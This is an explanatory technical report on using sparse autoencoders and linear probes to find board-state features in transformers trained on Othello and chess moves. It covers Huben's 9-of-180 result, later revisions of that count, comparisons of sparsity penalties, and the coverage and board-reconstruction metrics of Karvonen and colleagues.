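# Sparse dictionary discovery of board-state features in Othello and chess models

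## Board games, probes and sparse dictionaries

Interpretability researchers use sparse dictionary learning to study what neural networks compute internally. The technique takes a network's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large stock. Researchers hope that each part will match something a person can recognize, but they cannot check this independently in a network trained on ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the parts that should appear. From 2024 onwards, several groups therefore applied the technique to networks trained on records of Othello and chess games, for which a short program can work out the true position after every move. An older technique, the linear probe, had also shown that these networks hold the position in a form that is easy to read.

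### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it flanks at least one of the opponent's discs, meaning that an unbroken line of them lies between the new disc and another of the player's own along a row, column or diagonal. All flanked discs flip to the player's colour. For example, if a row has an empty square followed by two white discs and then a black one, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

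Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reduce legality to three conditions: the square must be empty, the move must flank, and it must be the player's turn. The first is easy to check from a list of moves. A filled square never empties, so a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it already appears in the list. Colour is much harder to determine because a disc can flip many times, and its current colour depends on the order of the moves and the discs around it at each one. A network that predicts legal moves from the list alone needs some substitute for tracking these flips.

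### Two models that see only moves

Both models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps one running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. The model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

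Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations*. The model has 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary consists of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training set held 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, so the model had no strategy to learn. It received no rules and no information about the board, such as which squares are adjacent. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, down from 93.29% before training. Memory of past games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues removed all games that began with one of the four opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, and the retrained model still erred in only 0.02% of cases. Another model, trained on about 112,000 games between human players, made illegal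 predictions in 5.17% of cases.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human Othello dataset had been too small. He trained chess models, called ChessGPT, on 16 million human games from Lichess. ChessGPT reads a game as a string of characters in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") and predicts the next character from a vocabulary of 32. The 8-layer version plays legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer version 99.8%. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used a chess model with the 8-layer architecture for their dictionaries, but they report a legal-move rate of 99.8%.

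Each Othello token is a complete move, but a chess move takes several characters, and halfway through "Nf3" the knight has no clearly defined square. Researchers therefore read the chess model's activations at the full stop after each move number, when White is about to play. Human games also contain regularities beyond the board position, such as signs of the players' skill. Karvonen could tell weak players' games from strong players' games with 88.6% accuracy using the 8-layer model's activations, compared with 70.2% using those of an untrained copy.

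### Reading the board with a linear probe

A linear probe tests whether a chosen fact is present in the activations. For one Othello square it computes

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{x})$$

where **x** is the 512-number residual stream after some move and *W* is a table of weights with one set of 512 for each possible answer, for instance black, white and empty. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers replay many games to obtain the correct answers, adjust *W* until the probe reproduces them, and then measure its accuracy on games it has not met. Sixty-four squares with three answers each need 98,304 weights. The probe is too simple to work out disc colours from a move list by itself, so high accuracy means that the network has already done the work.

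Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares, only modestly better than the 26.7% error of a probe fitted to an untrained network. A probe with an extra hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT tracks the board, but in a form that no linear probe can extract.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for linear probes trained on colour labels.

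The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent. Let *s* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *s·m* is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores *m* along some direction, a linear probe can recover *m* at every move with a weighted sum. It cannot recover *s·m*, because the direction that indicates "black" on Black's turns indicates "white" on White's turns, and the probe's weights are the same on both. A hidden layer can combine *s* with *m*, which explains why the nonlinear probe succeeded. Empty squares don't have this problem. Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 47% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would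 score about 74%. The colour probes in the two papers scored between 75% and 80%.

This mover-relative coding suits the game because the flanking rule is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves or only to the opponent's. The move number doesn't always determine whose turn it is, because the same colour moves twice in a row when a player has to skip. The move list doesn't record skips, so Cao and colleagues determine whose turn it is by replaying the game.

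In chess, Karvonen trained one set of probes on positions before White's moves and another on positions before Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same color, which removes the difficulty. The probes, trained on 10,000 games, assigned each square one of 13 labels: blank or one of six piece types for each side. They classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model and 99.6% in the 16-layer one. Probes on untrained copies reached about 75%, mostly because many squares are blank.

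A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so these researchers also edited the activations. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream to turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Karvonen edited the chess model's activations to delete the piece it was about to move. This raised the share of the 8-layer model's moves that were legal on the altered board from 41.0% to 90.4%. In the case he illustrated, deleting one pawn also made the probe's reading of the other pawns less clear.

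Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found linear board representations that generally strengthen with depth in deeper models and that influence the next move at certain layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

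These papers number layers differently. Li and colleagues label activations 1 to 8, by the number of layers that have already acted. Cao and colleagues count from 0, so their "layer 5" is what Karvonen and colleagues call after the sixth layer. This report counts layers from 1, and "after layer 6" means the residual stream as it leaves the sixth layer. The mover-relative probes of Cao and colleagues score 99.40% after layer 6, 99.48% after layer 7 and 99.43% after layer 8. The board is about equally readable at all three points, so after layer 6 is a reasonable place to train a dictionary. Nanda and colleagues label their columns 0 to 7, and their colour-probe results do not align clearly, layer by layer, with those of Li and colleagues, so only the best values from those two papers can be compared safely.

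### The sparse autoencoder

Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning that a probe can only test for the features its designer chooses, and the designer may choose the wrong ones. Dictionary methods instead learn features from the activations alone.

The standard version is the sparse autoencoder, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied to a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used it because single neurons make poor units of explanation. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Superposition works if only a few features are present at once, which suggests recovering the features by searching for a large set of directions, few of which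 are active on any one input.

The autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of latent activations **f**, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of **x** from that list:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The vector **b**_d is a learned baseline that the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder adds back at the end. Each row of the encoder matrix *W*_e holds one latent's weights on the activations. The bias **b**_e shifts each latent's cut-off, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero, so a latent is active only when its weighted sum exceeds its cut-off. The columns of the decoder matrix *W*_d make up the dictionary, and each column is the direction that one latent contributes when it is active.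 For the board-game models, **x** has 512 entries, and Karvonen and colleagues used dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

Training minimizes, on average over many activations, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent activations, weighted by the constant λ. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could use any number of latents. A larger λ reduces the total activation used to explain each vector, and in practice the number of active latents, but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The penalty uses total activation because the number of active latents, the real target, changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The decoder's columns all have length 1, since otherwise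 the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny activations and very long columns. The baseline version by Karvonen and colleagues uses the distance itself instead of its square. Later designs change the penalty or how latents activate, and a related model, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input.

A single latent therefore applies a weighted sum and a cut-off to the residual stream, much as a probe does. A probe for "my disc on d3" gets its weights from thousands of positions with that fact marked true or false, whereas the autoencoder is trained only for reconstruction and sparsity, without any board states. Afterwards, someone has to run games through the dictionary, note when each latent fires, and search for a board fact that fits. If no latent fits "my disc on d3", the dictionary may have missed information that the network holds, or it may have captured that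 information in other units, such as a latent for a whole group of discs. A square-by-square search would record both cases as failure.

### Measures of a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. It measures sparsity, and lower values mean sparser explanations. Loss recovered measures how well the network still works when the reconstruction replaces its own activations:

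$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H_*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

Here *H* is the network's error in predicting the next token: *H*_orig with the original activations, *H*_* with the reconstructions, and *H*_0 with the activations set to zero. If the three errors were 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0, loss recovered would be 95%. Bricken and colleagues caution that a network with a part switched off is a very weak baseline, which makes the dictionary look better than it is. The baseline is even weaker here, because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers have computed. L0 and loss recovered are also both calculated without reference to the board state.

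To compare a latent with a board fact, researchers treat it as a yes-or-no detector that says yes when its activation passes some threshold. Suppose White has a knight on f3 in 1,000 of 10,000 positions, and a latent fires in 500 positions, 475 of them with the knight there. Its precision, the share of firings that are correct, is 0.95. Its recall, the share of true cases it catches, is 0.475. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

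$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

and comes to 0.63. A high F1 requires both to be high. It is also a stricter test than accuracy when most answers are "no". Karvonen's probes on the untrained 8-layer chess model got 75% of squares right, yet their F1 for the opponent's knights was 0.49, against 0.99 in the trained model.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen position where the fact holds gets a higher activation than one where it does not, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't account for how common the fact is, so it can overstate how well a latent detects a rare one. For example, if a fact holds in 100 of 10,000 positions and an on-off latent fires in 90 of those and in 990 of the others, its AUROC is 0.9, but its precision is 0.08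 and its F1 is 0.15. An AUROC from one paper and an F1 from another can therefore give very different impressions of the same latent.

### Why language offers no comparable check

Calculating precision and recall requires a list of true facts, which nobody has for ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether their autoencoder was working but found nothing satisfactory, and wrote that to some extent they were "wandering in the dark". They relied on inspection by eye, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models whose true features they knew. For a few latents they could write a test. Arabic script, for instance, occupies known Unicode ranges, and one latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with a score based on those ranges. They chose these cases because they were easy, and noted that no simple program could do the same for a latent about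 fantasy games.

Automatic scoring did not solve this problem. In one test, a language model described each latent and then used the description to predict when the latent would fire. Latents from a transformer with random weights had a higher median score than those from the trained one, largely because many of the random transformer's latents fired on a single token and were trivial to describe.

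Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed chess as a setting where the exact state of the world is known. Karvonen and colleagues later used this property to evaluate dictionaries. They list 768 yes-or-no facts for chess, one for each of twelve piece types on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello, all of which can be determined by replaying the game. They derive two scores, coverage and board reconstruction, from such lists.

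Replaying a game shows what is on the board, but not what the network represents. Li and colleagues' colour labels were correct for every disc, yet their linear probes failed. The network may also rely on more than the board state. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, Othello-GPT often arrives at the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. They suggest that late in the game it may combine simpler cues, such as whether an empty square lies at the border or has the mover's discs around it. A dictionary latent for such a cue would be a real discovery about the network, but it would not match anything on a list of single squares.

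## The first Othello tests: 9, then 33, of 180 square states

The simplest way to check a dictionary against the board is to take each possible state of each square and look for a single latent that detects it. Robert Huben, who posts online as Robert_AIZI, did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT* (2024). He called the square states "called-shot" features because he had named them before training any dictionary. If a dictionary found them, that would be some evidence that dictionaries also find the important features of language models, and if it didn't, researchers would have a concrete test case for improving their training methods.

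### A weaker Othello-GPT and its probes

Huben did not have Li and colleagues' model, so he trained his own with the same architecture, making two passes through 640,000 random games, a small fraction of the data they had used. His model made illegal predictions 5% of the time, which he attributed to the shorter training. The error had fallen smoothly during training, and he estimated that a few hundred or a few thousand times more data would bring it down to the original model's 0.01%.

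He then trained a linear probe for each square on 100,000 labelled games, with the mover-relative labels "empty", "own" and "enemy". The probes read the residual stream after the MLP in layer 6. (This section uses each author's own layer numbers, because it is not always clear whether they start at 0 or 1.) He left out the first and last few moves, where his probes did worse. The probes misread 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% for Hazineh and colleagues, but this was still accurate enough to show that the weaker model also represents the board linearly.

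A probe and a latent do not produce the same kind of output. The probe has three weight vectors per square and a latent has one, so Huben needed a single direction for each state. The three vectors mean little separately, because the softmax depends only on the differences between their scores, and adding the same vector to all three changes no prediction. He therefore used what he called rectified directions. For "empty" on a given square, the direction is

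$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{empty}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbf{w}_{\text{own}}+\mathbf{w}_{\text{enemy}}\big)$$

and any vector added to all three weights cancels out. Projecting the residual stream onto this direction gives one number per position, as a latent does, so AUROC can score both.

Sixty-four squares with three states each give 192 rectified directions. All but 12 had an AUROC above 0.9, and those 12 belong to the four centre squares. The centre squares hold discs from the start, so "empty" has no true cases there, and their discs can flip throughout the game. Huben treated the other 180 as the states that a dictionary could reasonably be expected to find. He chose 0.9 as the threshold because the probes exceeded it for almost every state, and called the choice semi-arbitrary. The probes and the dictionary read the same layer of the same model, so the states the dictionary was expected to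 find were already known to be readable there.

### Nine latents for empty squares

The autoencoder followed the design of a 2023 paper that Huben had written with Hoagy Cunningham and others. It had tied weights, meaning that one matrix *M* served as both encoder and decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=M^{\top}\mathbf{f}$$

Each latent thus used the same direction to detect its feature and to reconstruct it, and the decoder had no learned baseline. The dictionary held 1,024 latents, twice the width of the residual stream. Huben trained it for four passes over 100,000 games. He chose an L1 weight of 0.077 from a sweep to balance sparsity against reconstruction. On average, 12% of the latents, about 122, were active on each position. The reconstruction left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

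Nine latents passed the threshold, and all nine detect whether a square is empty. No latent passed for disc ownership, where the highest AUROC was 0.86 on a corner square and 0.828 away from the corners.

Huben pointed out that the successes are the easy cases. Recognizing an empty square doesn't require tracking flips, and neither does identifying the owner of a corner disc, which can never flip and so always belongs to the player who placed it. The latents are computed from the residual stream, not the move list, so they don't perform these checks themselves, but the model may compute such facts earlier or store them more prominently.

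To check whether the nine depended on one particular training run, Huben trained the autoencoder ten times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Across the runs, the square states it found clustered in the corners and the ring of 12 squares around the centre. Only corner latents scored above 0.9 in any run at telling own discs from enemy discs. The first moves of every game fall in the inner ring, and discs there affect which later moves are legal. Huben suggested this as a reason why those squares were prominent but did not test it.

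### Near misses

A latent could fail as a classifier and still point in roughly the right direction. For each of the 192 rectified probe directions, Huben found the dictionary direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. He judged the two sets to be relatively close, and argued that a cosine of 0.6 is enough for a latent to be a nearly perfect classifier. That is far above the absolute cosine of about 0.035 that Cao and colleagues give for two random directions in 512 dimensions.

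But a latent for several squares could also have a cosine of about 0.6 with each square's direction. If three squares had perpendicular directions and one latent pointed along their sum, its cosine with each would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, and it would detect any one of them poorly. Comparing directions therefore cannot distinguish a slightly rotated single-square latent from a latent for a group of squares.

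Huben found a probable case of the second kind when he looked at latents that lay close to a probe direction but classified badly. The activations of one latent fell into two clear clusters that did not match any square being empty, own or enemy. On the boards where it fired most strongly, all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs. It fired more weakly when the neighbouring line from E2 to E6 was all white. Huben described the line by colour and not by owner, so it is unclear which the latent follows. He also identified the pattern by inspecting the top boards by eye, and gave no figure for how often the latent fires without such a line. He found patterns much harder to see in Othello boards than in English text, and could mostly test only hypotheses he had thought of and programmed. He left the great majority of the latents unexplained, and some may have equally clear meanings.

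Legal moves were another natural candidate, because the model's whole task is to predict them and 60 latents out of 1,024 would cover every move. Several latents scored fairly well as detectors of a legal move, but many of them detected only that the square was empty. If a square is empty in half of all positions and a move there is legal in half of those, a perfect detector of "empty" has an AUROC of 0.83 for "legal", even though it carries no information about flanking. Huben separated the two kinds of detector by plotting a latent's activations for legal moves, for empty squares where the move was illegal, and for occupied squares. In some plots the first two distributions were nearly identical.

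### Objections, and the rise to 33

The report drew detailed criticism, and Huben reran parts of the experiment in response. One criticism was that the game model, which broke the rules in 5% of its predictions, might represent the board less clearly than a better model would. Huben agreed that clearer features should be easier to find, but replied that his model was good enough for the probes and that a dictionary's failure to match them was still worth knowing about. He also asked whether large language models would count as sufficiently trained by the same standard.

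Two replications on Li and colleagues' original Othello-GPT supported Huben. A group in MATS, a research training programme, had trained dictionaries on layer 6 under Nanda's supervision, using several sizes and L1 weights. They told Huben that their results were extremely similar to his and that they no longer saw a need to write them up. Another researcher, who had trained dictionaries of 512 to 1,024 latents, also rarely found latents for single squares in the later layers. Neither gave a count, so the replications confirm the general pattern but not the figure of nine.

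The choice of layer mattered most. When Huben trained dictionaries throughout his model, layers 2 and 3 gave the best results, with up to 30 high-accuracy classifiers at layer 3. These classifiers were for squares in the inner ring and along the edge of the board, with only one for the ring of 20 squares between them. The layer result agrees with the other researcher's finding that single-square latents are more common in the middle layers, while latents in later layers tend to respond to combinations of neighbouring squares.

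Probe results gave little reason to expect this. Nanda and colleagues' probes became accurate by layer 4 and stayed accurate in later layers. But a probe measures whether information is readable, while a dictionary trained for reconstruction favours whatever makes up most of the activation vector. Hazineh and Zhang concluded from their interventions that Othello-GPT develops and uses its board representation in the middle layers. By the end the model needs only the legal moves, so the single-square directions may contribute less to the vector even if they remain readable.

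Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, worried about the tied weights and the missing decoder baseline. Tying is a restriction when features overlap, because the best direction for detecting one feature has to avoid its neighbours and so differs from the direction the feature adds to the residual stream. Huben trained an untied version and found a small improvement, mainly in layers 2 to 4, but the middle ring was still missing. He raised the headline figure from 9 to 33 of 180. Most of the increase came from changing the layer, since the earlier run at layer 3 had already reached 30. The 180 is still the number of square states the probes could read at layer 6, so the numerator and denominator come from different layers.

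It is less clear how long the autoencoders should be trained. Huben ran his sweep with a single pass through the data, but four passes gave a clearly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. A commenter took this as a sign that the autoencoders were far from fully trained and suggested using 10 or 100 times more data. Huben listed using more data and testing on the original model as next steps.

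Huben also had not tested how well the model predicts moves when the reconstruction replaces its activations, as Bloom pointed out. Without that test, the missing square states may lie in the 17% of variance that the dictionary failed to explain. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, later ran this check on a 6×6 Othello model. Legal-move accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% with the dictionaries in place, compared with 99.62% without them. But simple rules about the game could almost perfectly predict 35.8% of autoencoder latents in the first layer and only 6.8% in the last. Latents in late layers can therefore be hard to match to board facts even when the reconstruction barely reduces the model's accuracy.

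Bloom also predicted that individual latents would fire too rarely to match the probe directions one to one, and the arithmetic of AUROC bears him out. Take a latent that fires in a share *r* of the true cases and never in a false one. It ranks a true case above a false one whenever it fires, and ties with it at zero otherwise, so

$$\text{AUROC}=r+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+r)$$

To pass 0.9, a latent must catch more than 80% of the true cases. If a square holds an enemy disc in a quarter of positions, its latent must fire in more than a fifth of all positions, whereas Huben's latents fired in 12% on average. A latent that catches half the true cases with no false positives scores only 0.75 and counts as a failure. Karvonen and colleagues later counted such latents as successes by requiring only 95% precision. Huben defended his level of sparsity by arguing that a perfect dictionary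 would need 64 active latents, one for the state of each square, so 122 were enough. But the L1 penalty does not favor that solution over one that uses fewer, more specific latents.

Bloom's broader complaint was that Huben had claimed too much, since the model need not work in terms of individual squares. Huben toned down his abstract and limited himself to the claim that the interpretable features in a network may not be the same as the interpretable features a dictionary finds. One example is enough to establish this, and his results support it for the autoencoders he trained. They do not show that a dictionary trained with a different penalty or more data would miss the same squares.

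### An earlier look at the original model

A 2023 student project at MIT, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, had already applied autoencoders to Li and colleagues' model. The students suspected that dictionaries do well on small language models because text offers many separate cues, such as Arabic script, while Othello requires a model to build up its answer over several layers. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 and 32,768 latents and compared the reconstruction errors with published ones for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

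With 8,192 latents, the mean squared error on Othello-GPT ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 over layers 0 to 4, against 0.06 to 0.15 for Pythia. The students took this gap as support for their suspicion, but squared error depends on the size of the activations, which can differ between models for reasons unrelated to the task. Dividing each error by the variance of the activations would have given a fairer comparison. The effect of the L1 penalty is easier to interpret because the comparison is within one model. Tripling the L1 weight with the dictionary size unchanged raised the error at layer 4 from 0.74 to 3.06, and quadrupling the number of latents lowered it only to 2.60.

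The students also looked for meaning in the layer 4 latents without using a list of square states. They first guessed that some latents would mark the region of the last move, so they grouped the moves after which each latent fired into 3×3 regions of the board. They rejected the idea because most latents fired after moves all over the board. They then did the same for the next move and found hundreds of latents tied to only one or two regions. For latent 15 in a dictionary of 4,096, the next move fell in one region at the bottom of the board in 90% of the positions where the latent's activation exceeded 0.001, and in 93% of those where it exceeded 0.01.

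They attributed this partly to good strategy, which makes some moves predictable. That cannot be right for Li and colleagues' synthetic games, which involve no strategy. If the test positions came from such games, a hit rate of 90% means that almost all the legal moves lay in that region, as can happen late in a game when few squares remain. Latent 15 would then detect where legal moves are, which fits the tendency to represent legality that other researchers saw in later layers. Because the project never counted classifiers for square states, its results cannot be compared directly with Huben's 9 or 33.

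### Changing the sparsity penalty

In *Research Report* (2024), Andrew Quaisley used Huben's code and model to study alternative sparsity methods and test whether the L1 penalty caused the low count. The penalty is known to push activations below their correct values even when the right latents are active. Quaisley trained all dictionaries at layer 3 on 100,000 games, with untied weights and a bias in both the encoder and the decoder, and varied only the sparsity method.

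Quaisley also changed the scoring slightly, counting each square state once, whereas Huben had counted two latents for the same state twice. The baseline with Huben's L1 penalty found 29 states, or 35 by Huben's method, close to his 33. A dictionary with no penalty found one. Sparsity therefore produces nearly all the single-square latents, though too much of it may also break squares up into more specific combinations.

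| Method | How it encourages sparsity | Square states found, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Reconstruction only | 1 |
| L1 | Charges for total activation | 29 |
| Smoothed L0 | Charges for a smooth approximation of the number of active latents | 38 |
| "Freshman's dream" | Charges less when a few latents hold most of the activation | 21 |
| Without-top-*k* | Charges only for activation outside the *k* largest | 28 |
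| Plain top-*k* | Sets all but the *k* largest activations to zero | 34 |
| Leaky top-*k* | Shrinks all but the *k* largest activations | 45 |
| Dimension reduction | Like leaky top-*k*, but chooses the number to keep for each input | 43 |

The leaky version, which did best, finds the *k*-th largest activation, *b*, and leaves activations of at least *b* unchanged. It multiplies smaller ones by ε/*b*, which keeps them below the small constant ε. The best run had *k* = 70 and ε = 0.5. Setting ε to zero gives the plain top-*k* rule. The best plain top-*k* dictionary had 15.1% dead latents (latents that never fired), while the leaky dictionaries had none. The small activations that the leaky version keeps may have helped by keeping every latent in use during training. A commenter suggested that better starting weights would have prevented the dead latents without the leak. Zhang found plain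 top-*k* harmful because it forces the same number of latents to fire on simple positions as on complicated ones.

Differences of a few states in this table mean little. For each method, Quaisley trained perhaps 8 to 16 dictionaries at a time, dropped those with poor sparsity or reconstruction, counted classifiers for the rest, and used the results to choose the next batch. The table gives the best dictionary from each search, and Quaisley did not repeat runs with new random seeds to measure how much the count varies by chance. The dictionaries also differed in sparsity, with 32.6% of activations above 1.0 in the best smoothed-L0 dictionary but only 3.8% above 0.01 in the best dimension-reduction dictionary. Quaisley presented the work as a search for methods worth further study, not as strong evidence against L1.

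The improvement from 29 to 45 still suggests that part of Huben's shortfall came from the training method, but the best dictionary detected only a quarter of the states that the probes did. Quaisley suspected that the game was partly responsible, because the rules of Othello tend to produce long lines of discs of one colour, which a dictionary can represent more compactly than separate squares. Chess pieces are less constrained by their neighbours, so Quaisley expected a chess model to yield more single-square latents.

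## Scoring dictionaries against the whole board in Othello and chess

Huben and Quaisley counted the square states for which a dictionary had one accurate latent. That count gives no credit to a dictionary that splits a fact among several latents, or to one whose latents each stand for a group of pieces. Karvonen and colleagues therefore scored each dictionary on coverage, which measures how well single latents match single board facts, and on board reconstruction, which measures how much of the position can be determined from all the latents together.

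They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the residual stream after layer 6, using two sizes, four designs and a wide range of sparsity penalties. Two of the designs used a new training method called p-annealing. Each autoencoder trained on 300 million tokens. In Othello, where a token is a move, this is roughly twelve times what Huben's dictionaries received in four passes over 100,000 games. Training took less than a day on one GPU and scoring took less than five minutes, so they could score every dictionary with a program instead of inspecting latents by eye.

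### From activations to yes-or-no answers

Karvonen and colleagues list 768 board-state properties for chess and 128 for Othello. Each property is a function that takes a position and returns 1 or 0. Neither list includes empty squares, so the nine latents that Huben first reported, all of which detected empty squares, would have scored close to zero on these measures.

As with the earlier probes, the Othello labels are "mine" and "theirs", and the chess readings all come from just before White's move, so "mine" always means White. This avoids a problem that can be seen in a chess latent found by Karvonen and colleagues. It fired for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. They suggested that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one step in front of the opponent's back rank. If pieces had been labelled by colour and positions taken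 from both players' turns, the latent would have seemed to detect two unrelated facts.

A property is either true or false, but a latent's activation can be any number from zero upwards. To compare the two, Karvonen and colleagues chose a threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and counted latent *i* as "on" when its activation exceeded that fraction of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x})>t\cdot f_i^{\max}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

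Karvonen explained in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post about the work, that they took each latent's maximum activation over 256,000 tokens and tried ten thresholds, from 0% to 90% of that maximum. At 0%, a latent counts as on whenever it is active at all.

He used latent 172 of a chess dictionary as an example. White has a knight on f3 in 98% of the positions where this latent is active, and in all of those where it exceeds 20% of its maximum. Black has a bishop on g4 in 79% of the positions where the latent is active, and in 98% of those where it exceeds half its maximum. The latent therefore reliably indicates the knight at a low threshold and both pieces at a high one. It does not reliably indicate any black pawn's square, at least at the 20% threshold he examined. A bishop on g4 attacks a knight on f3, so the latent may respond to this common arrangement.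 A reader of the post wondered whether it marks a particular opening, which would also explain why the black pawns vary while the two pieces do not.

### Coverage

To calculate coverage, Karvonen and colleagues take each property *g* on the list 𝒢, try every latent as a detector for it, and keep the highest F1. Coverage is the average of these best scores:

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\;\max_{t}\,\max_{i}\;F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

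A dictionary scores 1 only if it has a perfect detector for every property. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Karvonen and colleagues illustrated the calculation with two properties, a white pawn on b6 and a black queen on h7, for which the best latents have F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.23. Both count equally in the average, so a poor detector for a rare piece placement can lower the score as much as a poor detector for one that occurs in most games.

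A dictionary can score above zero on coverage even if its latents carry no information about the board. If a property holds in a quarter of all positions, a latent that fires on every position has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1 for it, so its F1 is 0.40. The same latent can contribute a similar score for every other property that is about as common, because the formula allows one latent to be the best match for any number of properties. This baseline is high in Othello, where about half the squares hold a disc and each disc belongs to one of two players. It is much lower in chess, because any one kind of piece is rarely on any one square.

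The maximum score to expect from a faithful dictionary is also uncertain. If a network stores the board as groups of pieces, a faithful dictionary will contain latents for those groups, and few of them will detect single squares well. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen allowed that a dictionary that correctly captures the model could have a coverage well below 1. A low score may reflect how the network stores the board rather than a fault in the dictionary.

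### Board reconstruction

Karvonen took the idea for the second measure partly from studies of human players. Chess experts are very good at remembering positions from real games but not randomly placed pieces, which suggests that they store familiar configurations rather than a list of 64 squares. If a network does something similar, a latent for a configuration will be right about several squares whenever it fires but will miss most positions where any one of those squares is occupied. He and his colleagues therefore looked for latents with high precision and ignored their recall.

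For a given threshold, the scoring has four steps:

1. Run 1,000 games through the model and the dictionary, and record which latents are on at each position.
2. Calculate each latent's precision for every property, and label the latent with all the properties for which it reaches 95%. Some latents receive several labels and others none.
3. Run another 1,000 games. At each position, find the latents that are on and place every piece named in their labels on an empty board.
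4. Compare the rebuilt board with the true one, calculate the F1, and average over all positions.

In symbols, the prediction for property *g* is

$$P_g(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x})=1 \text{ for any latent } i \text{ with label } g\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the score is

$$\mathrm{Rec}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{t}\;F_1\big(P(\mathbf{x}_n),\,\mathbf{b}_n\big)$$

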